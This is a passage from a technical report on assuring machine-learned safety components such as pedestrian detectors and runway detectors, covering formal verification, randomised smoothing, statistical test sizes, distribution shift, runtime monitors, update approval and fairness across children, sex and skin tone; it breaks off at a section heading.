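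TorchLean does this checking in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if a small, well-tested core program can confirm each step. George and colleagues define the network once in Lean and use that definition both to run the network and to check certificates from outside tools, which removes much of the conversion problem. The proof does not cover the fast code for graphics processors, so users still have to trust it.

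Proving a network's properties directly in a proof assistant, without a verifier to do the search, is much less promising. Slides from a talk at the Topos Institute (2025) call it infeasible because networks are massive and have no meaningful parts. A mathematician can divide a long proof into lemmas, each about something understandable, but a network's individual ReLUs are not understandable in this way.

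Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, write a verifier called Vibecheck over two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 56 fewer questions than the winner and giving no wrong answers. Several established tools, including NeuralSAT and CORA, settled fewer questions and gave some wrong answers. Although an AI wrote Vibecheck, its proofs come from the same kinds of bounding and splitting that competing tools use. The competition doesn't yet require any tool to supply a checkable proof, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

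Certificates will matter more if AI writes more verifiers, because fewer people will have read the code. AI-written, machine-checked proofs could be most useful for the certificate checker, because a proof that the checker accepts only valid certificates has to be written only once and then applies to every network.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Engineers can also make the network easier to verify by using certified training. The training program calculates bounds on the worst output within a ball around each image and adjusts the parameters to improve those bounds. Fewer ReLU inputs can then change sign within the ball, which makes the bounds tighter.

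The cost is lower accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained this way, each of which alpha-beta-CROWN tested on 10,000 images with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Four of them classify the small CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Largest change | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
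| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the share of inputs proved robust and that share plus the timeouts. At 2/255, it is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one. The wide network has the lower proved share but may be more robust. An assessor who compares only the proved shares could therefore choose a less robust network because it is easier to verify.

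At 8/255, proved accuracy is far below the more than 70% that the best RobustBench models keep under attack. Some of that gap may come from weak attacks, but most of it probably comes from the restrictions that certified training places on a network, since networks trained this way misclassify more than four in ten unaltered photographs.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a robustness guarantee for networks of any size because it uses only the network's outputs. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. A slightly altered image produces nearly the same collection of noisy copies, so a label that leads by a wide margin will remain the most common.

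In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved exactly how far this protection extends. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and *p* the probability that the network gives the most common label to a noisy copy. If *p* is above one half, the label cannot change for any alteration with an ℓ₂ size below

*r* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For *p* = 0.99 it is 2.33, because 99% of the area under the curve lies to the left of that point. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and the noise is 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

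A change of 1.16 is very small for a whole image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each value by only 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps between black and white. Concentrating the change would not turn even one black pixel white, which takes a change of 1.73. A raindrop or a sticker changes the image by far more than the guarantee covers.

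The guarantee is also statistical. Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so the system estimates a lower limit from a sample. If all 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, *p* is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises only to about 1.9. At 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in 1,000 may be wrong. A camera that delivers thirty images a second could therefore produce one wrong certificate every 33 seconds on average, although the label itself may still be correct.

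Smoothing with 1,000 noisy copies per image would also require the car to run its network 30,000 times a second. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed version, so the manufacturer cannot certify the network with noise and then run it without noise. Noise of 0.5 can also completely hide a distant pedestrian. Smoothing is better suited to offline checks of large classifiers, on which exact methods time out, than to running an emergency brake.

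### Standards and conversion

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023, covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving the robustness of neural networks. It gives manufacturers and assessors a common vocabulary and procedure, but leaves them to decide which property to prove and how large a disturbance to allow. Because it is not a harmonised European standard, following it gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act.

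EASA regards formal verification methods as limited to local evaluations. This is correct for images, since each proof covers only images very close to one test image. The objection is weaker for components with few inputs, as ACAS Xu shows. The 2026 competition also included small networks, with two to six inputs, that certify the safety of a control system. Their properties must hold for every state the system can be in. The best tools settled all 12 cases, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

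Aircraft makers can also verify properties other than robustness. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, and some of the properties require the estimate to move in the right direction when certain readings change. An engineer can justify such a rule from physics, but justifying a perturbation limit of 8/255 is much harder.

A proof about the trained network may no longer hold once engineers convert it for the aircraft's computer, for example by storing its parameters with fewer digits. EASA's objective IMP-06 requires the applicant to verify that no such conversion has adversely altered the model's properties. The safest way is to run the verifier again on the converted network, but engineers can also bound the difference between the two versions. In the hand-worked example, if conversion changes the output by at most 0.1 anywhere in the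 set, *y* is still at least 0.2 and the property still holds. If conversion could change the output by 0.4, the original proof is no longer enough. The competition's new format for stating properties, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows a property to involve more than one network, so engineers can use a verifier that supports it to prove such a bound directly.

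## Showing that performance will hold in operation

Formal proofs about images cover only small changes to pictures the engineers already have. On the street, the cars will meet millions of pedestrians nobody has photographed, and the manufacturer needs reasons to expect the miss rate measured in development to hold for them too. Statistics can supply those reasons as long as conditions on the street resemble those in the test data. When conditions change, the statistical guarantee no longer applies, and safety depends on a person or system detecting the change.

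### EASA's demand for generalisation bounds

EASA requires applicants to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" (objective LM-04) and to verify them on the test data (LM-14). Such a bound has two tolerances, *ε* and *δ*. The generalisation gap, measured here from the error on the training data, is smaller than *ε* with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*. The tolerance *δ* allows for an unlucky data sample, such as one with few hard cases.

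EASA's example comes from statistical learning theory:

gap < √( (*d* · ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *N* )

*N* is the number of training samples and *d* is the VC dimension of the model family, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples for which the family can reproduce every possible labelling. For example, straight lines on a sheet of paper can divide three points that are not in a row into any two groups. They can't do this for four points, so their VC dimension is 3. A family with a very large VC dimension can fit almost any labels, including wrong ones, so a good result on the training data is weaker evidence that the model will perform well in operation.

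Suppose *d* is one million, which is modest for a network with several million parameters. The engineers have 100 million samples and choose a *δ* of 5%. Then 2*N*/*d* is 200, its logarithm is 5.3, and the fraction under the root is 0.053. The bound is 0.23, or 23 percentage points. It therefore guarantees only that a detector that misses 3% of pedestrians in training will miss fewer than 26% in operation. Lowering the bound to one percentage point would take about 124 billion samples. A camera recording thirty images a second would need 130 years to collect them, and most would be nearly identical to the ones before them.

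EASA concedes that generalisation bounds for large models are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of training data. A bound has to hold for every model in the family and every possible distribution of inputs, so it is extremely pessimistic for any particular network. Compressing the network can help, because a simpler model has a tighter bound. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP project, lists misunderstood bounds among the common pitfalls. It also notes that some measures based on norms correlate negatively with generalisation, so an applicant who relied on one could pick the worse of two networks.

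### Bounds from fresh test data

Engineers can avoid the problem by testing the detector on data that played no part in training. Once they have fixed the parameters, each test image is a simple trial that the detector passes or fails, and the size of the network no longer matters. With about 15,000 independent test images, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one. EASA accepts this approach for now, but notes as a drawback that the applicant needs a large test set as well as a training set.

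Demonstrating a very low failure rate requires more data. The invented budget for the braking system allowed one failure in 10,000 encounters. If that is the true rate, the probability of seeing no failure in *n* encounters is 0.9999ⁿ, which drops to 5% at about 30,000 encounters. A test of 30,000 encounters without a failure therefore supports the requirement at 95% confidence. For the same confidence, the engineers need about 47,000 encounters if the detector fails once and about 63,000 if it fails twice.

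These tests are hard to pass. A detector ten times better than required, with one failure in 100,000 encounters, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000. A sensible manufacturer would plan a longer test that tolerates a few failures, but it has to decide this before testing starts. If it intends to stop at 30,000 encounters when there are no failures and to continue to 47,000 after a single failure, a detector exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

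Finding enough encounters is also a problem. In the invented example, a car needs to brake for a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours, so 30,000 encounters take 30 million hours of ordinary driving. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would cover that in a year, with the new detector running in the background without control of the brakes. But someone still has to identify the pedestrians the detector missed. If the cars save a recording only when the driver brakes or the radar reports an obstacle, a pedestrian whom both the driver and the radar missed is not counted. Staged encounters with dummies are quicker to arrange, but they are not a random sample of real encounters.

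This kind of testing is impractical for the strictest failure rates. Showing that a system meets a limit of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one machine. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about ordinary safety-critical software in 1993, and it applies at least as strongly to machine-learned components.

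### When 30,000 encounters are fewer than they seem

The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent and representative of operation, and both conditions are hard to meet. If the test drivers had ten encounters on each of 3,000 trips, those on the same trip would share a street, a time of day and a dirty windscreen. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of encounters per trip and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.2, the 30,000 encounters are equivalent to only about 10,700 independent ones. Even with no failures, they would support a failure rate of 1 in 3,600, which is not good enough.

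In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find the runway in images taken during landing. They kept all images of the same runway together when splitting the data into training and validation sets, because a random split would have put near-identical pictures in both. Their main test set has 2,212 images but only 79 runways, so the sample size for judging whether the network will find a runway it has never seen is closer to 79. Even a perfect result on all 79 would show only that the network fails on fewer than about 1 in 27 new runways.

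The engineers can also spoil a test set by using it too often. If they see a poor result, collect more images of children and train again, the test set has influenced the model. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test data and force the applicant to create a new, independent set. For safety-related applications, it forbids any overlap between the test data and the training or validation data, and it prefers real test data, supplemented with synthetic data where appropriate.

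### Checking that the data cover the ODD

EASA counts a dataset as representative if its developers sampled it independently and according to the right distribution. For simple quantities such as time of day or image brightness, engineers can test this with ordinary statistics. Suppose fleet records show rain in 10% of driving. A random sample of 10,000 independent images should then contain about 1,000 rainy ones, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 60. A test set with 700 rainy images is therefore not a random sample. EASA wants applicants to set the requirements for such a check before choosing it, so that they don't pick a method because their existing data passes it.

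Brightness and weather describe an image only crudely, and nobody can list all possible backgrounds behind a pedestrian. EASA therefore suggests a discriminator, a function that estimates how likely it is that a dataset comes from the expected distribution. It must return a high probability for data from that distribution and a low one for other data. Engineers can check both requirements without labels, which makes the check less work, but its value depends on which unsuitable data they try.

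A representative sample may still contain very few examples of rare conditions, so applicants also have to show coverage. Under LM-16, they evaluate the model on all pairs of ODD parameters. If the engineers describe the braking system's ODD by six parameters with four ranges each, there are 4,096 combinations of all six but only 240 pairs of ranges, such as "dusk and wet road". Testing 240 pairs is feasible, since each recording covers 15 of them. However, dangerous situations may involve three conditions at once, and a test of every pair can miss a short pedestrian at dusk on a wet road. One recording per pair is also too little evidence, because the engineers need about 300 encounters without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 100 in a single pair.

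The MLEAP project tested many of the available methods for assessing whether data are complete and representative, using tables, images and speech. It identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, but no method isolated even a subset of them. The tests on speech data produced nothing useful. The consortium concluded that no single method or tool is enough and that experts have to interpret the results. An assessor should distrust a single "representativeness score" and ask which conditions the engineers considered and how many independent recordings they have of each condition.

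A simple check of the training data against the written ODD can reveal unsuitable images. Dario and colleagues compared a published set of 12,212 runway images with the approach path in their ODD and found that only 64% of the images lay inside it. They removed the rest before training. Without this check, they would have trained the network partly on images from positions from which the aircraft was never supposed to land.

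### Kinds of distribution shift

Even with well-sampled data, a test measures performance only under the conditions at the time of the test. In a University of York review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use a traffic-sign detector made for Europe to explain why a model may meet inputs it can't handle. A Chinese sign lies outside the detector's operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples. A third sign may be well represented in the data, but the model may still not have learned it because of the training settings the engineers chose. The engineers would respond to the first case by restricting where the car may drive, to the second by collecting more images, and to the third by retraining the network.

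Changes over time also take several forms:

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example for the pedestrian detector | Can engineers see it without labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | More driving at night than in the training images | Usually |
| Label shift | How common each answer is | A new school brings more children onto the route | Partly |
| Concept shift | The correct answer for the same input | The manufacturer decides that people on electric scooters count as pedestrians | No |
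| Semantic shift | The kinds of object in the scene | Delivery robots appear on the pavement | Sometimes |

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs *p*(*x*) changes while the relation between input and label, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues trace it to faults in the hardware or software, changes in the surroundings and biased sampling. Faults are easy to overlook because they can change the inputs even when the surroundings stay the same. For example, a car's camera mounting may loosen over time and blur every image slightly, or one software module may send a temperature in Celsius to another that expects Fahrenheit.

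### How much accuracy models lose

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it than on the original, even though the researchers had not intended any shift in the data.

WILDS, a set of benchmarks that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, uses shifts that arose naturally. In one task, a network must recognise tumour tissue in microscope images from five hospitals. Networks trained on images from three of them correctly classified 93.2% of new images from the same hospitals, but only 70.3% of images from a hospital not used in training. Guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy at the new hospital also varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting values. Training methods meant to cope with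 shifts did not consistently do better than ordinary training.

Also in 2021, John Miller and colleagues compared many models on many shifts and found that those with higher accuracy on familiar data were usually more accurate on unfamiliar data too. Plotted on suitable scales, the results fell close to a straight line, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". If this always held, engineers could choose the detector that did best in summer and expect it to do best in November too, though with lower recall. The same study reported exceptions, including the tumour task.

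Later work suggests that the pattern is much less reliable. Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues showed in 2025 that it is often a product of averaging. They searched standard benchmarks for groups of unfamiliar images that did not follow the pattern, and found groups, sometimes containing more than half of the test set, on which models with higher accuracy on familiar images did worse. This can happen if a model gains accuracy from a clue that is useful only in the original setting, like the snow behind the bears. In work presented the same year, Amartya Sanyal and colleagues showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can also reverse the relationship.

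An overall improvement is therefore poor evidence that a particular danger has been reduced. A detector that beats another by two points on average may still be worse at detecting people under umbrellas. Salaudeen and colleagues deliberately searched for groups for which the overall improvement does not hold, so their results do not show how often an engineer would meet one by chance. Safety engineers have to look for such groups anyway, because those are where people get hurt.

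### A sepsis predictor at a new hospital

One of the best-documented failures outside a benchmark involved a model that estimated hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives. Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, sold the model, which based its estimates on patients' records, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

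Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to one without, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63. At an alert threshold Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, 18% of the total. About one in eight of these (843) involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of all cases.

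Different patients are probably only part of the explanation. The two evaluations may also have defined sepsis differently, or counted predictions that came too late to help. This uncertainty is a good reason to insist on a written test protocol, since a hospital that read only the figure of 0.83 could not have known what it referred to. According to the health news outlet STAT, Epic revised the model in 2022 and recommended training it on a hospital's own data before use. The Michigan team found the problem without access to the model's parameters, and any hospital with good records could have done the same before switching on the alerts.

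### Three kinds of runtime monitor

In aviation, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, treat checking that inputs fit the expected distribution as a precondition for any performance guarantee. This is the job of a runtime monitor. Dario and colleagues distinguish three types and tried all of them on their runway detector:

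- An ODD monitor checks the operating conditions. Theirs used the aircraft's position and attitude, as GPS and motion sensors would supply them, to see whether the aircraft was on the permitted approach path.
- An OOD monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. Theirs measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied it is) and number of edges, and rejected the image if any of these was extreme by the standards of the training images.
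- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs of an error inside the network or in its output. Theirs recorded the range of values near the end of the network during correct detections, and rejected an image if its values fell outside.

ODD monitors mostly consist of written rules, so engineers can verify them like other conventional software. The monitors need extra sensors, though, and these don't cover every operating condition. The runway study's data included no weather information, so the monitor could not check that part of the ODD. In a car, a rain sensor and a light sensor would help, but neither measures glare on a wet road.

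The runway detector was wrong on 20.2% of the main test images under a strict standard that required its box to closely overlap the true one. The following table gives the results as shares of all images, except for the last column, which can be calculated from the others.

| Monitor | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
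| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out of model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors. The combined gain was close to the sum of the separate gains, so Dario and colleagues conclude that the types of monitor complement one another. However, they also conclude that the system rejects far too many correct images for safety-critical use.

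The last column is even less encouraging. The model was wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed all three monitors, compared with 20.2% of images without monitors. The monitors rejected 41% of all images and caught errors on 9.7% of all images, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on 8.2%. On their own, the ODD and OOD monitors were barely better than chance at finding errors, but the out-of-model-scope monitor caught almost twice as many as chance would.

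The ODD monitor was not built to meet this standard. An aircraft outside the permitted approach should not rely on the detector even when the detector is right, so the monitor was right to reject some of the "correct, rejected" images. The comparison still matters to anyone who hopes to deduct the failures the monitor catches from the detector's failure rate. If a pedestrian detector fails in one encounter in 1,000 and a monitor catches 90% of the failures, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000, assuming the fallback works. If the monitor catches only 48%, the combined rate is about 1 in 1,900.

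### Unusual inputs are not the same as errors

Dario and colleagues build on a 2023 argument by Joris Guérin and colleagues that out-of-distribution detection is at best a rough proxy for error detection. A model may handle an unusual input correctly, and it may fail on one that looks ordinary, as adversarial examples show. A detector that has never learned to recognise wheelchair users will miss them even in clear weather, when the image has normal brightness and a normal number of edges.

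The study's second experiment shows the difference between the two ideas. Dario and colleagues damaged the test images with five effects, including fog, blur and noise, at three strengths each. With the mildest noise, the detector was wrong on 31.9% of images, and the OOD monitor caught all of these errors. But it also rejected another 67.9% of all images, which the detector had handled correctly, so almost nothing got through. In medium fog, it caught about three-quarters of the errors and wrongly rejected 59% of all images.

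Under medium frosted blur, by contrast, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the OOD monitor caught less than a sixth of the errors, probably because this blur barely changed the four properties the monitor measured. The out-of-model-scope monitor did no better. Under the strongest noise, it caught 4.7 percentage points of the 81.6% error rate. It relies on values inside the same network that the noise has disturbed, so it is poorly suited to detecting that network's failures.

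Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for damaged images because such images are rare in practice. This is reasonable for sensor noise, but not for fog at an airport that has it every autumn morning. The study used deliberately simple monitors and tested them on single, synthetic images. More advanced methods may perform considerably better, and a real system could wait for several rejections in a row before reacting.

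The appropriate fallback depends on the system. A pilot can take over or break off the landing. A self-driving car has to slow down and stop somewhere safe. Switching off is a doubtful fallback for an emergency brake that assists a human driver, because a detector that finds 70% of pedestrians in fog still protects more people than no detector. Engineers might keep the detector running, warn the driver and let the radar trigger the brake on weaker evidence. They would have to count the extra false alarms in the hazard analysis.

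### Tracking drift

Runtime monitors check a single input or a few seconds of input. Drift is gradual and may not be visible in any single image, so engineers look for it by comparing data from the whole fleet with a fixed reference. EASA now suggests that aviation authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage data drift and falling performance after deployment.

The failure rate is the monitored figure that matters most for safety, but changes in it take the longest to detect. If the true failure rate of the braking system doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000 encounters, the manufacturer would expect 20 failures in 100,000 encounters instead of 10. An alarm set at 16 failures would have an 84% chance of detecting the change, and a 5% chance of going off when the rate has not changed. But 100,000 encounters take 100 million hours of driving. A fleet of a million cars would need about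 four months to drive that long, and in that time the brakes would fail about ten more times than they would have at the original rate.

Engineers therefore also track quantities that respond sooner. About 2,000 independent labelled pedestrians are usually enough to show that the share of pedestrians missed in single images has risen from 3% to 4%. Engineers can also count how often the radar reports an obstacle where the camera found none, or how often a driver brakes hard while the detector is silent. These signals need interpretation, because a team that checks fifty of them every week, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will see two or three alarms a week even when nothing is wrong.

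Performance in operation is much easier to check when the true outcome becomes known quickly. The National Academies point out that a car which predicts where a pedestrian will walk can compare its prediction with what happened a few seconds later and adjust its stated uncertainty. A hospital may learn only days later whether a patient had sepsis, and treatment prompted by the alert may have changed the outcome. The committee found little in the research literature, standards or engineering practice on evaluating learned components once they are in operation. This is one of the more serious gaps for a safety engineer, because concept shift does not show in the inputs and can be detected only with fresh labels.

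### Approving updates in advance

Engineers usually respond to drift by retraining the model on newer data. Under traditional rules, a significant change to an approved product may need a new approval, so a manufacturer can be left with a detector it knows is outdated. In the United States, the FDA's predetermined change control plans offer medical device makers a way to avoid this. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for such plans in December 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

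The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, such as retraining a tumour detector on images from new scanners. A modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each update, including the results an update must achieve. The plan also contains an impact assessment of the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company may release updates that follow it without a new application. A change outside the plan, such as using the detector for a different disease, goes through the normal procedure.

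Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act similarly covers high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. It does not treat changes as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first conformity assessment. EASA's 2024 guidance is stricter, ruling out systems that learn during operation and requiring applicants to confirm that theirs cannot. Car makers can send updates over the air, but under UN Regulation No. 156 they must first assess whether an update affects the vehicle's type approval and, if it does, obtain an extension.

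The value of a plan approved in advance depends on the test each update has to pass. Suppose a manufacturer tries twenty updates, all exactly at the limit of 1 failure in 10,000 encounters, and tests each on 30,000 encounters with no failures allowed. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reducing that to about 5% would require testing every update on roughly 60,000 encounters without a failure. Collecting fresh test data each time does not remove this effect, but it is still necessary because engineers who reuse one test set for years gradually fit the model to it.

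## Setting and testing fairness requirements

Manufacturers can test every update and still overlook worse performance for some people if they measure only the overall miss rate. Retraining can make a detector better at detecting adults and worse at detecting children, and the overall rate may still improve because most pedestrians are adults. Manufacturers therefore need requirements for separate groups of people, and must decide which groups to test and which error rates to compare.

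### When unfairness is a safety failure

Suppose a hazard analysis allows the detector to miss at most 5% of pedestrians, and in a test it misses 3% of 9,000 adults and 20% of 1,000 children. That is 270 adults and 200 children, or 4.7% of all pedestrians, so the detector passes. Yet children are 10% of the pedestrians in the test and 43% of those it misses. On a route past a school, where 30% of pedestrians are children, the same detector would miss 8.1% of pedestrians.

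This is a safety failure as well as an injustice, because a child who steps into the road faces a miss rate four times the limit. Unfairness and danger can also occur separately. A detector that misses 1% of adults and 2% of children is unequal but within the limit for both, while one that misses 20% of each is equal but far too dangerous to use.

A safety requirement should therefore set a maximum miss rate for every group. A limit on the difference in miss rates between groups is a separate requirement with a different justification. It is not enough on its own, because the manufacturer can meet it by making the detector miss more adults.

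### Four definitions of fairness

Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness. Four of them cover most of what an engineer would want to require.

| Definition | What it requires | Pedestrian detector | Diagnostic tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal miss rates | The model misses the same share of real cases in each group | The most useful measure | Essential when a missed disease is dangerous |
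| Equal false-alarm rates | The model flags the same share of people without the condition in each group | Does not apply | Important when an alarm leads to surgery or other risky follow-up |
| Calibration | Among people with a score of 0.8, 80% have the condition, whatever their group | Of little direct use | Essential when a doctor reads the score as a probability |
| Individual fairness | Similar people get similar outputs | Useful as an extra test | Hard to apply, because doctors may disagree on which patients are similar |

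Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* why a requirement for equal false-alarm rates across groups does not apply to a pedestrian detector. A false alarm is a box drawn where there is no person, so it has no age, sex or skin tone. The manufacturer still has to limit false alarms, but only for the detector as a whole.

Individual fairness goes back to a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. It required the difference between a model's outputs for two people to be no larger than the difference between the people, measured on a scale suited to the task. This resembles the norm-ball definition of robustness, but it measures relevant differences between people instead of pixel changes. A tester could alter only the skin tone of a pedestrian in an image and check whether the detector still finds them. The result depends on how realistic the altered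 image is, and the test cannot expose a weakness that affects everyone in similar clothes or light, whatever their skin tone.

### Why a diagnostic tool cannot satisfy every definition

In 2017 Alexandra Chouldechova, who was studying software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, showed that some of these definitions conflict whenever a condition is more common in one group than in another. The argument needs only arithmetic. Let *p* be the prevalence, the share of a group that has the disease, and *m* the miss rate. The tool correctly flags a share *p*(1 − *m*) of the group. Let *v* be its precision, the share of flagged patients who really are ill. For each correct alarm there are then (1 − *v*)/*v* false ones. Dividing the false alarms by the healthy share of the group, 1 − *p*, gives the false-alarm rate:

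false-alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.1 in each of two groups of 2,000 patients, with prevalences of 0.5 and 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 1,000 | 400 |
| Ill patients flagged | 900 | 360 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 225 | 90 |
| All healthy patients | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False-alarm rate | 22.5% | 5.6% |

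A healthy patient in group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group B. If the developer instead sets the miss rate and the false-alarm rate to 10% in both groups, the tool's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, becomes 90% in group A and 69% in group B. Better engineering cannot remove this conflict unless it eliminates false alarms. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result for calibrated scores in 2016.

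The developer has to choose between fairness measures, and the harm from each type of error is the best guide. For a deadly disease that is treatable if found early, a sensible requirement limits the miss rate in every group and has the developer publish the precision for each, so that doctors know how far to trust a positive result. The problem largely does not arise for a pedestrian detector, because a false alarm involves no actual pedestrian and so cannot be assigned to a group.

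### Children and pedestrian detectors

Every study that compares children with adults finds that detectors miss children more often. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) tested 33 detection methods on urban photographs. The 24 best methods all missed children more often than adults, by a factor of about 1.4 on average. This evidence is weak because only about 41 of the 589 labelled pedestrians (7%) were children, one person did all the labelling, and none of the photographs were taken from a car.

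In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight neural-network pedestrian detectors on street images from four driving datasets. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult, and a third settled disagreements. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of 591 children and 23.8% of 19,524 adults. Every detector missed a larger share of children than adults on every dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 comparisons.

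The results for individual detectors show why the gap between groups is a poor way to choose one:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 |
| Faster RCNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 |

Of the eight detectors, CSP has the smallest gap between children and adults, yet it misses half the children. Faster RCNN has a much larger gap but misses only a quarter of the children, so it is the better choice for them. Brandão found the same pattern. The most accurate method had one of the largest gaps but still found more children than the second most accurate.

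Children may be harder to detect because they are smaller, because they run, crouch and play, or because training images contain few of them. Li and colleagues favour the first explanation, because the people whom all the detectors missed tended to have small bounding boxes, as children do. Even if size explains the gap, it does not make the gap acceptable. A 1.1-metre child 20 metres from the car appears as tall in the image as a 1.76-metre adult at 32 metres. The car has to brake for anyone at 20 metres, so a fair test compares children and adults at the same distance, not at the same size in the image.

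### Disagreements about sex and skin tone

The evidence on sex is weaker. Brandão found no significant difference between women and men. Li and colleagues also found none overall, with the detectors missing 21.5% of women and 20.3% of men. At night, however, the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, a significant difference that was almost absent by day. A manufacturer that tested only in daylight would not have found the difference, so engineers should test combinations of groups of people and conditions from the ODD.

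Reports on skin tone have been the most contradictory. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, sorted pedestrians in a US driving dataset into lighter and darker skin tones. They scored eight models by average precision, which combines the share of people a model finds with the share of its boxes that are right. When a box had to overlap closely with the true one, the models averaged 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. Under a looser overlap rule, the averages were 92.0% and 91.4%.

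The models therefore found both groups about equally well but placed the boxes less exactly around darker-skinned people. For an emergency brake, an inexact box is less serious than a missed person, but it still matters if the car uses the bottom edge of the box to estimate distance. The comparison also included only 100 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculate that confirming a gap of five percentage points would require about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people.

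Li and colleagues used the looser rule on other images from the same dataset and also found almost no average difference, so the two studies agree more than their titles suggest. On average, the detectors missed 29.7% of darker-skinned people and 30.2% of lighter-skinned people, but three of the eight missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often.

An earlier version of the study by Li and colleagues reached a different conclusion. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* reported that detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned people. According to *Children and people with darker skin face higher street risks*, a news summary of those results, six of the eight detectors performed equally well on both groups, while YOLOX and RetinaNet were about 30% less likely to detect darker-skinned people.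 In the revised paper, both detectors miss lighter-skinned people more often. The 7.5% figure is therefore out of date, and an assessor who finds it in a safety case should ask for the revised results.

### Differences that are not demographic

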